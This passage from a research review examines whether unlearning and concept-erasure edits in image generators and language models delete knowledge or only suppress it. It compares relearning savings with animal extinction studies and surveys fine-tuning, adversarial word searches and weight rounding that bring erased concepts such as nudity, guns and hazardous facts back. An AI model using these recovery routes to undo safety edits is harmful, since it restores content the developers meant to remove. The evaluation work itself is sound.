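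*TINA+* also reports that the starting noises for four different objects look alike, while the activity they produce inside ESD's edited models falls into four clusters. This makes it less likely that the noise contains a visible picture. But any competent image network, even one that had never seen a church or a fish, would probably respond differently to the two as they took shape.

### What the earlier inversion result still supports

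The false results from the untrained network do not simply carry over to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. Those results depend on the energy of the starting noise collapsing, and the noises that Rusanovsky and colleagues found did not show this collapse where they give figures. In the EraseDiff example, the energy was about 14% too high. A single church picture on a church-erased model scored 23,050, an energy about 2% too low, which is well within what *TINA+* allows. The edited models were therefore not just returning a faint copy.

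Rusanovsky and colleagues' good reconstructions are weak evidence that the models remember churches, because they tested no model that had never learned the concept. Their ratio doesn't solve this problem, because an untrained network has learned neither churches nor ordinary photographs. It should therefore reach both from similar noise and score near 1, which they interpret as a sign of memory. A model trained on everything except churches might score only slightly higher.

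Their comparison shows that the edits did little to change the model's ability to generate the pictures themselves. After erasure, a church was usually about as easy to reach from noise as before, and about as easy as any other photograph. That fits what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, and it counts against any claim that these methods made churches nearly impossible to generate. Neither inversion study tested gradient ascent, which best resisted the earlier probes and is therefore the strongest candidate for real deletion.

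## How fast the erased concept is relearned

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the edited model on the erased concept and measure how quickly the concept returns. Unlike tests that vary only the prompt or the starting noise, this changes the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can do the same, so fast relearning matters in practice whatever its cause. But it is weak evidence about whether the concept was deleted unless we know how quickly a model that never had the concept would learn it.

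### Savings

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a long series of experiments on his own memory. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. After a day, relearning took him about a third less time than the first learning had, and after a month still about a fifth less, although by then he could not recite the lists. His measure, savings, therefore detects memories that a test of recall misses. For a network it is

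$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{naive}} - T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{naive}}},$$

where $T_{\text{relearn}}$ is the training time the erased model needs to reach some fixed level, and $T_{\text{naive}}$ is the time a learner without the memory needs to reach the same level.

Suppose an erased model draws recognisable churches after 300 steps of fine-tuning, and a model trained on everything except churches needs 400. The erased model needs 25% fewer steps, so its savings are 25%. If it had needed 500 steps, its savings would be −25%, meaning that its earlier training and erasure had made churches harder to learn.

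Ebbinghaus could compare his relearning time with the time he first took to learn the material. Researchers who don't have a Stable Diffusion model trained without images of churches need to find another learner that is new to the concept, or design a test that doesn't need one.

### Fast and slow reacquisition in animals

Extinguished responses are often relearned quickly. A rabbit that took hundreds of trials to learn to close its inner eyelid at a tone, and then stopped, relearns the response in far fewer trials.

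But relearning is not always fast. In 1986 Mark Bouton reported that rats relearned a fear more slowly after long extinction than other rats learned it for the first time. His laboratory later found slow relearning with food as well. It also found that rats relearned faster outside the room where extinction had taken place.

Bouton explains the difference by the number of pairings in the original training, which was usually much larger in the experiments that found fast relearning. An animal that has had hundreds of pairings in a row has learned that one pairing tends to follow another, so the first pairing after extinction reminds it of the original training. A rat that had only a few pairings gets a much weaker reminder, and the room still leads it to expect that the signal is safe. In support of this, Bouton and colleagues found that rats relearned more slowly if they had received occasional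 pairings *during* extinction, because a single pairing was no longer a clear reminder of the original training.

The earlier arithmetic with the tone and the room predicted that a rat relearning in the extinction room would be exactly as slow as an untrained one. Real rats can be even slower, probably because an animal that has heard a tone many times without consequence pays less attention to it. These rats had not lost the memory, since renewal can bring such fears back. A lack of savings is therefore poor evidence of deletion, and relearning more slowly than an untrained rat shows that the earlier history left something behind.

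### Fine-tuning without a naive control

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model in two ways. The first was 500 steps of DreamBooth, a common tool for teaching an image model something new, such as a particular dog, from a small set of pictures. The second was about 200 steps of ESD's own training in reverse, so that the word "church" pushes the picture towards churches again.

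The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the object, in percent.

| Erased with | Object | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| ESD | Tench | 68.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 19.8 |
| ESD | Average of ten | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | Church | 77.0 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| UCE | Tench | 68.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
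| UCE | Golf ball | 93.3 | 68.5 | 90.5 | 15.0 |
| UCE | Average of ten | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. In their test, the model relearned one object, the cassette player, in under seven minutes on a single graphics card. The cassette player was an odd choice, because the classifier recognised one in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures.

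Liu and Zhang's only control was the original model before the edit. It shows how much there was to recover, but not how much the same fine-tuning would have taught a model never trained on churches. This is a serious gap for DreamBooth, which is designed to teach models new things. They scored painters' styles by how well CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, matched the pictures to a description of the style. Rembrandt's style scored 0.186 in the original model, 0.044 after ESD and 0.870 after DreamBooth. Most of the rise after ESD must be new learning rather than recovery, because the final score is far above the original model's.

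Reversed ESD raises a different doubt. It trains the edited model towards noise predictions for the word "church". In the equations, these predictions appear to come from the original, unedited model, although Liu and Zhang also describe the method as using signals inside the erased model. If the original model supplies them, the edited model is copying churches from a model that can already draw them.

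The results for tench are more useful. Reversed ESD restored the fish to 72.0% in the model edited with ESD but only to 4.5% in the one edited with UCE. Two hundred steps of this training are not enough to restore tench in every model, so something about the ESD-edited model made tench easier to restore. Some knowledge of the fish may have survived in that model, or reversed ESD may undo ESD better than it undoes UCE because it is the same procedure run backwards.

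### Scoring the delay

A single reading after 200 or 500 steps says nothing about how the concept returned. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a score that covers the whole course of relearning. If $E(t)$ is the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning and $E^*$ is the error it finally settles at, the relearning convergence delay is

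$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^{\infty}\left[E(t) - E^*\right]dt,$$

the area between the learning curve and its final level. In practice they add up the differences over a limited number of steps.

The score combines how far a model starts above its final error with how long it takes to close that gap. Suppose one model starts 0.8 above its final error and closes the gap evenly over 100 steps, while another starts 0.4 above and takes 200 steps. Both areas are 40, though the second model took twice as long. Tran and Woo's analysis has the same two parts. For simple (convex) loss functions minimized by gradient descent, they show that the delay is at most the starting gap in loss times the "condition number", which describes how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Gradient descent is slow when the curvature is very uneven.

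They use this result to design an unlearning method that raises both parts. Gradient ascent increases the loss on the forget set, and repeatedly mixing a little random noise into the weights is meant to increase the condition number. The method aims to delay relearning as long as possible, but a network can relearn slowly and still have the memory, as Bouton's rats did. A model that had really lost the forget set would relearn it about as fast as a retrained model.

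The method worked as intended on image classifiers but not on Stable Diffusion, where Tran and Woo added their components to ESD and another erasure method, SalUn, with nudity as the erased concept. Adding noise to ESD lowered the nudity score of the generated pictures from 0.413 to 0.224, but the model relearned the concept slightly faster, with a delay of 524 instead of 538. All six of their variants relearned it faster than the methods they were built on. The eight delays, including those of the two original methods, range from 507 to 538. The comparison didn't include a model that had never seen the concept, so we can't tell whether a delay of 538 is long or short.

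### Testing facts that the retraining leaves out

Language models allow a neater test, because a researcher can retrain on some of the erased facts and ask about others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead, then after successful unlearning the weights should look the same, apart from the usual chance differences between training runs. In symbols,

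$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the edited weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They make the model unlearn a set of facts where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, such as the years of unconnected events. They then fine-tune the model on some of these facts and test it on the rest. If accuracy on the rest rises well above guessing, the answers must have come from the weights.

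They applied this mainly to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain set), and training on random wrong answers. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model that had unlearned only one format could not pass.

Three of the four sets contained facts from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, and questions from a benchmark on dangerous subjects. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would score 25% and appear to recover 31%. On the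 same assumption, a model with 88% recovery would have about 83% of the original model's margin above guessing.

Stronger unlearning made little difference. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, and the model still recovered the held-out dates. A model can therefore be badly damaged and still contain what the edit was supposed to remove. This may also be true of the image models edited with gradient ascent, which resisted earlier probes but drew many other things badly.

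The test also revealed a weakness in RepNoise, a method meant to make a model hard to fine-tune on a forbidden subject. RepNoise resisted fine-tuning under some training settings but not others, and when a wider range of settings was tried, accuracy rose to the original model's level. Relearning speed measured under a single setting can therefore depend on the choice of setting.

### The birthdays

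The fourth set consisted of invented names with random years of birth. Since no model could know these, Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning and then made the model unlearn them. In an early version of the experiment, the facts seemed to survive, but the set mistakenly included some names more than once with different birthdays. With the corrected set, recovery fell below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but stayed high after the third method, RMU.

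As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2%. If the model that had learned the birthdays scored near 100%, a recovery rate of 35% is close to what the control model would reach.

Deeb and Roger also ran the opposite control, on a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the unlearning could not have altered the knowledge in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays when they exist, which makes the result with the corrected set some of the best evidence that an edit has deleted anything.

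Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the network. Retraining on one fact would then not uncover another, so failing to recover a fact this way does not prove that it was deleted. Their demonstration covers only one way of hiding facts.

There are three possible explanations for why the birthdays seem to be erased while the historical dates remain. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Alternatively, the random facts may be easy to remove because the model stores each one separately from other information. The third possibility is that the isolated facts are still in the model, but retraining on some of them can't restore the others. The experiment with the two halves of the network counts against this last explanation, because some isolated facts did come back.

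Later work gives some support to both of the first two explanations. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle pictures as well as text, knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed much faster during unlearning than knowledge from the original training. It suggests that many unlearning methods are fine-tuning in reverse, so they work best on knowledge that fine-tuning added. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) tested only fine-tuned facts and found that they too become hard to remove selectively when they are entangled with facts the model should keep, for instance because both occur in the same passage about a person. A list of random birthdays has almost no such entanglement. Mixing invented birthdays into a model's original training data would distinguish the two explanations.

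In either case, the contrast is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, whose fictional authors the model learns about through fine-tuning. A method can appear to erase them thoroughly and still fail on what the model learned in pretraining.

Other researchers have since questioned this test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on some multiple-choice questions from TOFU considerably improved accuracy on held-out questions about *different* people, even though facts about one person should not help with another. The fine-tuning may have taught the model the multiple-choice format or a pattern that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The naive model rules out a large effect of this kind for Deeb and Roger's birthdays. No naive model exists for the historical dates, so some of the 88% could come from better guessing,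 though guessing seems unlikely to restore nearly all of the original accuracy on the exact years of unrelated events.

The held-out test has nevertheless become a common way to compare methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) refines it by comparing versions of the edited models that start from nearly the same accuracy, because methods differ in how far they initially lower accuracy, which makes the size of the later rise hard to interpret. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports one question whose result conflicts with the birthday result. When asked what year a person named Julia Brown was born, models edited with gradient ascent, gradient difference or wrong answers all chose the wrong year at first and the right year after retraining. This is very weak evidence because it comes from a single question with only four answer choices.

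### Recognising faces again

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to erase the faces of three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, from one such model while keeping its ability to recognise seven others. They tested thirteen unlearning methods in three ways. First, they added a sentence of context to the question, for example saying that the man is a veteran football coach. Second, they retrained the edited models on pictures of the three erased people, using the original model's answers. Third, they retrained them on unrelated pictures, which restored nothing.

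The table shows how often, in percent, six of the edited models named the right person. The smallest retraining set was 1% of the pictures, or about a dozen.

| Method | Forgotten three, plain question | Forgotten three, with context | Forgotten three, after 1% retraining | Other seven, before retraining | Other seven, after 1% retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 89.7 | not tested | 81.1 | not tested |
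| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 40.6 | 73.9 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 40.3 | 82.7 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 87.0 | 21.3 | 82.0 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The context also helps the original model, raising its score from 77.3% to 89.7%. Being told that a man is a football coach rules out most of the famous people he might be, so some of the edited models' improvement comes from having fewer possible answers. For SLUG, which edits a single layer, the rise from 4.3% to 32.7% is much larger than the original model's, but the original model had much less room to improve.

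Lin and colleagues did not test a model that had never seen these faces, and a dozen labelled pictures of three people might teach a capable model to recognise them. The last two columns help distinguish recovery from new learning, though they did not design them for that. SLUG had also damaged recognition of the seven people it was supposed to spare, leaving it at 21.3%. Retraining on pictures of the *other three* brought it back to 82.0%, slightly above the original model. Those pictures contain nothing about the seven, so their names and faces must still have been in the weights, and the edit had mostly stopped the model from naming people. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts support the same kind of inference. This suppression probably also explains most of what happened to the three forgotten faces. RAZOR and RMU show the same pattern.

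HFRU, which changes only the part of the network that processes the picture, and Mmunlearner had not harmed recognition of the seven, and both resisted the small amount of retraining. With more data, both relearned the forgotten people. HFRU named them in 96.7% of pictures after retraining on a quarter of the forget set, and Mmunlearner in 84.3% after half. But by then the models had been trained on hundreds of labelled pictures of three men, enough to learn the faces from scratch. They had also begun to fail on the seven, with HFRU's accuracy falling to 47.0%, so they may have been giving one of three names to everyone. NPO's resistance is no more informative, because the edited model could hardly name anybody.

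### Comparison with a naive learner

With small networks, researchers can supply the missing control by retraining the model without the erased concept. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made one image generator forget the digit 1 and another forget male faces, and compared each with its retrained control. The face generator relearned faster than its control, so it had kept some trace of male faces. The digit generator relearned more slowly, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign that the digit was gone. Given the experiments with rats, that seems too generous, because a generator without any trace of the digit should have relearned at about the control's speed. By contrast, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that on TOFU, models edited with gradient ascent or NPO recovered quickly, while a retrained model was slower than all the edited ones.

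The most careful measurement of how much faster a network relearns something it has forgotten concerns forgetting through disuse, not editing. Children adopted from abroad often lose their first language completely, yet as adults some relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this with speech-recognition models. They trained a model on German, then switched abruptly to French until it predicted the next piece of a French word about as accurately as a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

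The model lost its German quickly. Plantinga and colleagues saved its German output stage before switching the training to French, then later connected that stage to the part of the model that processes sound. After 4,000 training steps in French, accuracy had dropped to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the output stage received scrambled input. The output stage was predicting German from the preceding text and getting nothing from the audio.

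Plantinga and colleagues then trained the model on German again. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that knew only French. Learning any two languages might have given this benefit, so they also tested a model that had started with English and then switched to French. The German-first model needed 12.8% fewer steps than that one. The two figures imply that starting with English saved less than 2%, and that nearly all the savings came from having heard German.

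The researchers located the source of the advantage by swapping layers between the German-first model and a French-only one. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before the network distinguishes individual speech sounds, reduced the advantage most. The paper's summary describes the advantage as disappearing, but the main text reports only that a significant part of it was lost.

The model mostly kept a way of analysing sound that happened to suit German, and hardly any trace of German remained in the higher layers, where one would look for German words. A saving of 14% therefore doesn't mean that 14% of the German was still there, or that anyone could have extracted a German sentence from the model. An image model that had lost churches might likewise relearn them quickly because it had kept a good way of drawing stone and pointed windows. The 14% figure also can't be applied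 to erased models, because nobody removed the German on purpose, and thousands of steps of training on French changed every part of the network, whereas most erasure edits are brief and aim at one concept.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested whether savings can be specific to a single fact, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version of a small language model learned this sentence. A control version read about Myrorak and about zoridium equally often but never together, like Bouton and Peck's rats that received the tone and the food separately. A third version learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which made them forget, before Zhou taught each one the correct sentence.

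The version that had once learned the fact relearned it faster than the control learned it. Over the first 16 updates, its odds of giving the right answer grew on average by about 19% more. It needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the nearly four needed for a completely new fact, a saving of about 18%. The version taught the wrong element had no advantage over the control, so the benefit didn't come merely from practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element.

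The effect is small and had disappeared by the sixteenth update. The forgetting was also incomplete, since the first version's odds of answering correctly were still about one and a half times the control's when relearning began. The effect remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start statistically. A better experiment would compare two models that behave identically before relearning, but this proved impossible. One attempt to force deeper forgetting made the models match only because it damaged both so badly that they answered at random.

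Zhou had planned to count two versions as equivalent if a measure of the distance between their answers fell below 0.03, but no usable pair met that threshold. Even two models with the same history, trained with different random seeds, were at least 0.040 apart on average. The strictest standard of deletion, that no test can tell an edited model from a retrained one, has the same problem. A workable version has to allow at least as much difference as there is between two retrainings.

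## Return without any training on the erased concept

When a model can generate churches again after fine-tuning on churches, some of the recovery may be new learning. Animal experiments avoid this problem when fear of a tone returns after a period of waiting (spontaneous recovery) or after a shock without the tone (reinstatement). Neither involves further training on the tone, so the animal must have kept some record of the original pairings. Similarly, a network that regains an erased concept after training on something else must have kept some record of it, provided that the new data contain nothing about the concept and the same training doesn't produce the concept in a model that never had it.

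### Time and unsignalled shocks

In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* (2017), Haubrich, Machado and colleagues shocked rats in a box and the next day put them back in it for 30 minutes without shocks. When the rats returned a day later, they froze little. The researchers then tested separate groups of six to nine rats again after a further 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. The fear had not recovered after 7 or 14 days but had after 21 and 28, so a two-week experiment would have missed its return.

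Two further experiments suggest that the extinction memory had faded in the meantime. In one, 14 rats went back into the box for three minutes on days 7, 14 and 21. Their fear had not returned by day 28, but it had in ten rats that stayed in their home cages. The short visits did not reduce fear in rats that had never undergone extinction, so the visits probably worked by maintaining the extinction memory.

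In the other experiment, rats received cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis, right after a short visit. Among rats that had undergone extinction, those given the drug froze more the next day than those given an inactive injection. The drug reduced freezing in rats without extinction, so it doesn't simply make rats fearful. It seems to have weakened whichever memory was dominant, and weakening the extinction memory allowed the fear to return.

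The evidence in people is much harder to summarise. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies, most of which tested people about 24 hours after extinction. It gives no overall rate at which fear returns, because the studies differ too much in design and nearly all of them added a treatment, such as a drug or brain stimulation. Some found recovery after a day, while others found none after two days or a week. Sweating and startle, the two most common measures, often give different results.

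Many researchers report an "extinction retention index", which compares fear at the test with fear at an earlier stage. Anderson and colleagues cite a review that found 16 versions of this index in 37 studies. Many versions correlated only weakly when applied to the same data, so the choice of formula can change the result.

Anderson and colleagues tentatively conclude that recovery in people is strongest after 24 hours and weaker later, the reverse of what happened in the rats. But in some of the studies, the same people took both the early and the late test. The early test exposed them to the signal without the shock, which is further extinction training and may explain part of the decline.

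Gershman and colleagues found that shocks without the tone brought back far less fear in rats after gradual extinction than after ordinary extinction. This suggests that reinstatement isn't merely general nervousness caused by the shocks, which should have affected both groups similarly.

### Forgotten pictures in image classifiers

The cleanest experiment of this kind on networks used image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They then tried to make the classifiers forget 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class.

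They chose unusual-looking airplanes because a classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane whether or not that picture was in its training data. A model retrained without the ordinary airplanes scores almost perfectly on them, which leaves no difference to measure. A model retrained without the unusual airplanes got slightly under half of them right, whereas a model that had trained on them could memorise the answers.

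Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to about 50%, close to the retrained model. One of them, SCRUB, trains a model's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forget set, and another assigned random labels to the forgotten pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the edited models for ten more passes through the retain set, which contained none of the 500 forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model received the same extra training, and its accuracy on them did not change.

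The rise to 100% is too large to be explained by the removal of a bias against answering "airplane". If unlearning had created such a bias and the 4,500 remaining airplanes had removed it, accuracy might have returned to 50%, the score of a model without the bias. Siddiqui and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes. Many edited models again reached nearly 100%, while the retrained model's score remained very low.

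This evidence of suppression is about as direct as it can be, because the extra training could not have supplied the answers and the comparison model had the appropriate training history. But it concerns memory of individual pictures, while a concept like "church" depends on many thousands of them. A generator must also draw the concept, which is harder than choosing one of ten labels.

### Distance from the original weights

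Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the edited weights that would predict which models recover. The first measure is the ordinary distance between the original weights $w^P$ and the unlearned weights $w^U$:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(w_i^U - w_i^P\right)^2}.$$

The methods that failed worst, including SCRUB and random relabelling, had changed the model's weights only slightly. Methods that changed them more were better at preventing the erased concept from returning.

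The second measure, linear mode connectivity, depends on what lies between the two models. The researchers mixed them weight by weight,

$$w(m) = (1-m)\,w^P + m\,w^U,$$

and measured the accuracy of the mixture as $m$ went from 0 to 1. Between the original model and the retrained one, accuracy collapsed on the way. Between the original and the SCRUB model it did not, which suggests that SCRUB had found a slightly different version of the same solution.

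The paper tests three remedies based on the weight distance and loss barrier between the original and unlearned models. "Weight Distortion" adds random noise to every weight of the original model and then trains it on the retain set. A second method maximises the distance while keeping the model accurate on the retain set. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. A third method raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models. It created a larger barrier but moved the weights less and resisted recovery less well, so distance was the better predictor of resistance. The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

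A large distance from the original weights doesn't by itself show that a concept was deleted. If a programmer swaps two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, many weights change but the model's answers and memories stay the same. Enough swaps could move the weights a long way without erasing anything. The measure probably works here because none of the unlearning methods swaps neurons, and a method that stays close to the original weights has little room to remove much.

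### Image generators after ordinary fine-tuning

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on their own data. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that this fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept, an effect it calls "concept resurgence". In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a range of erasure methods.

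After erasing golf balls, for example, the researchers fine-tuned each model on ten other subjects in turn, including golf clubs, tennis balls, yoga mats and piano keyboards. Each subject had 50 pictures, which the model went through eight times. They generated the pictures with another image model, instructing it to leave out golf balls where these were likely to appear, and used a classifier to discard any pictures that contained one. For Van Gogh's style, the ten subjects were other styles, such as Impressionism and Cubism.

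The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The original model scored 98% for both.

| Erased with | Golf ball, after erasure | Golf ball, after fine-tuning | Van Gogh, after erasure | Van Gogh, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 54 | 8 | 44 |
| SalUn | 0 | 46 | 15 | 70 |
| SPM | 29 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| UCE | 1 | 11 | 31 | 53 |
| Receler | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

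George and colleagues' conclusion that erased concepts revive even after unrelated fine-tuning is too general. Golf balls hardly returned after erasure with Receler or UCE. The results for dogs in *The Illusion of Unlearning* differ even more between methods, rising from 18% to 100% after erasure with ESD and from 0% to 5% after erasure with UCE.

UCE's low scores don't show that it deleted golf balls or dogs, because a stable block passes this test as easily as deletion does. Lu and colleagues recovered erased concepts from UCE by adding noise. Fine-tuning on golf clubs probably does little to change how UCE's edited weights map the words "golf ball".

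The rise after ESD is slightly ambiguous because the new subjects were close to the old one. A model never trained on golf balls might combine golf clubs with tennis balls and produce an image that a classifier would accept as a golf ball. George and colleagues did not test such a model. This is less likely to explain a rise from 0% to 54%, especially because the images had to pass a classifier trained to tell golf balls from similar objects.

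Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, avoided most of this problem by fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog. They erased Van Gogh's style, guns or nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught the model the dog in 200 steps with three common tools, DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table shows the percentage of ordinary Van Gogh prompts that still produced the style. Co-Erasing uses example pictures as well as text, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method.

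| Erased with | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| UCE | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32 | 40 | 42 | 34 |
| SPM | 42 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| SHACE | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

These increases are small. All the scores for Van Gogh are multiples of two, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so ESD's rise from 2% to 8% may be only three pictures. Guns and nudity returned more strongly, though DreamBooth's four photographs of a dog can't have taught the model either concept. In a model erased with ESD, pictures of guns rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth. In a model erased with Co-Erasing, UnlearnDiffAtk's word search recovered nudity in 12% of cases before DreamBooth and 77% after.

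However, two word searches gave conflicting results for guns erased with ESD. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 20% to 51%, while P4D's fell from 47% to 24%.

### Stable attention heads

Li and colleagues trace the recovery to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They first fine-tuned the original model on five unrelated subjects and recorded how each head's output changed. They called a head stable if its output kept the same main directions and about the same strength. When they later fine-tuned erased models, the stable heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than the other heads' outputs were.

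They take this to mean that fine-tuning pulls these heads back towards their original state and undoes any erasure stored in them. But their plot compares models after fine-tuning, so it doesn't distinguish heads that returned to that state from heads that the erasure had barely changed.

SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure and makes the edit elsewhere. The researchers measured the effect of this choice in an ablation, varying one part of the method at a time. The figures are percentages for guns, before and after DreamBooth.

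| Heads frozen during erasure | Ordinary prompts | Searched words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

Freezing any 30 heads prevented most of the recovery. Choosing stable heads made no difference with ordinary prompts. With searched words, it mainly lowered the score *before* fine-tuning and only slightly reduced the later rise. So the fix works, but the evidence only weakly supports stability as the explanation. Perhaps an edit limited to fewer weights is harder to disturb.

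SHACE remained effective when the researchers extended DreamBooth to 600 steps, with guns appearing in 8% of pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE offers no general guarantee against deliberate retraining on the erased concept.

### Sentence form in language models

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning a language model on a small set of loosely related text can restore what it had unlearned. In one test, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. The natural explanation was that the passage returned because the text was on a related topic, and a later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm that text on closer topics restores more.

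Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so a model that went through each set once received more training from the larger ones. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

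They then compared topic and sentence form directly, using TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. A version of Llama 2 had to forget ten of these authors and was tested on whether it could give their full names from details such as place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

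To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one text into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

For instance, "cat" and "cut" score 0.67 because one of their three letters differs. The set about different authors averaged 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors averaged 0.23.

Training on questions about different authors restored more names than training on questions about the same authors after all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates. The questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the missing names, for example in sentences saying where each author was born. Those sentences may not have helped because language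 models often can't reverse a fact they have learned. The questions about different authors contained none of the missing names, so those names must still have been in the weights.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by analyzing the stock phrase in the answers, "The full name of the author is", separately from the name. During unlearning, the phrase became improbable faster than the name did. Training on other authors made the phrase probable again, and the model then produced the name. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from the low probability of the opening phrase. Yoon and colleagues also tested models trained to refuse, which were far more vulnerable to this kind of recovery.

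They had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the method could no longer succeed by blocking one phrase. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rephrased set, no names returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers on the retain set scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. However, the relearning test still used the original wording, so relearning with questions about other authors in many wordings might bring the names back.

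### Rounding the weights

Recovery can occur without any training. Developers usually store each language model weight in 16 bits, and users often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this rounding, called quantization, can restore unlearned knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that this requires no forget set or special prompt. Rounding follows the same rule whatever the model has unlearned, so it can't supply a missing fact.

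*QUAIL* (2026) gives the usual explanation. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

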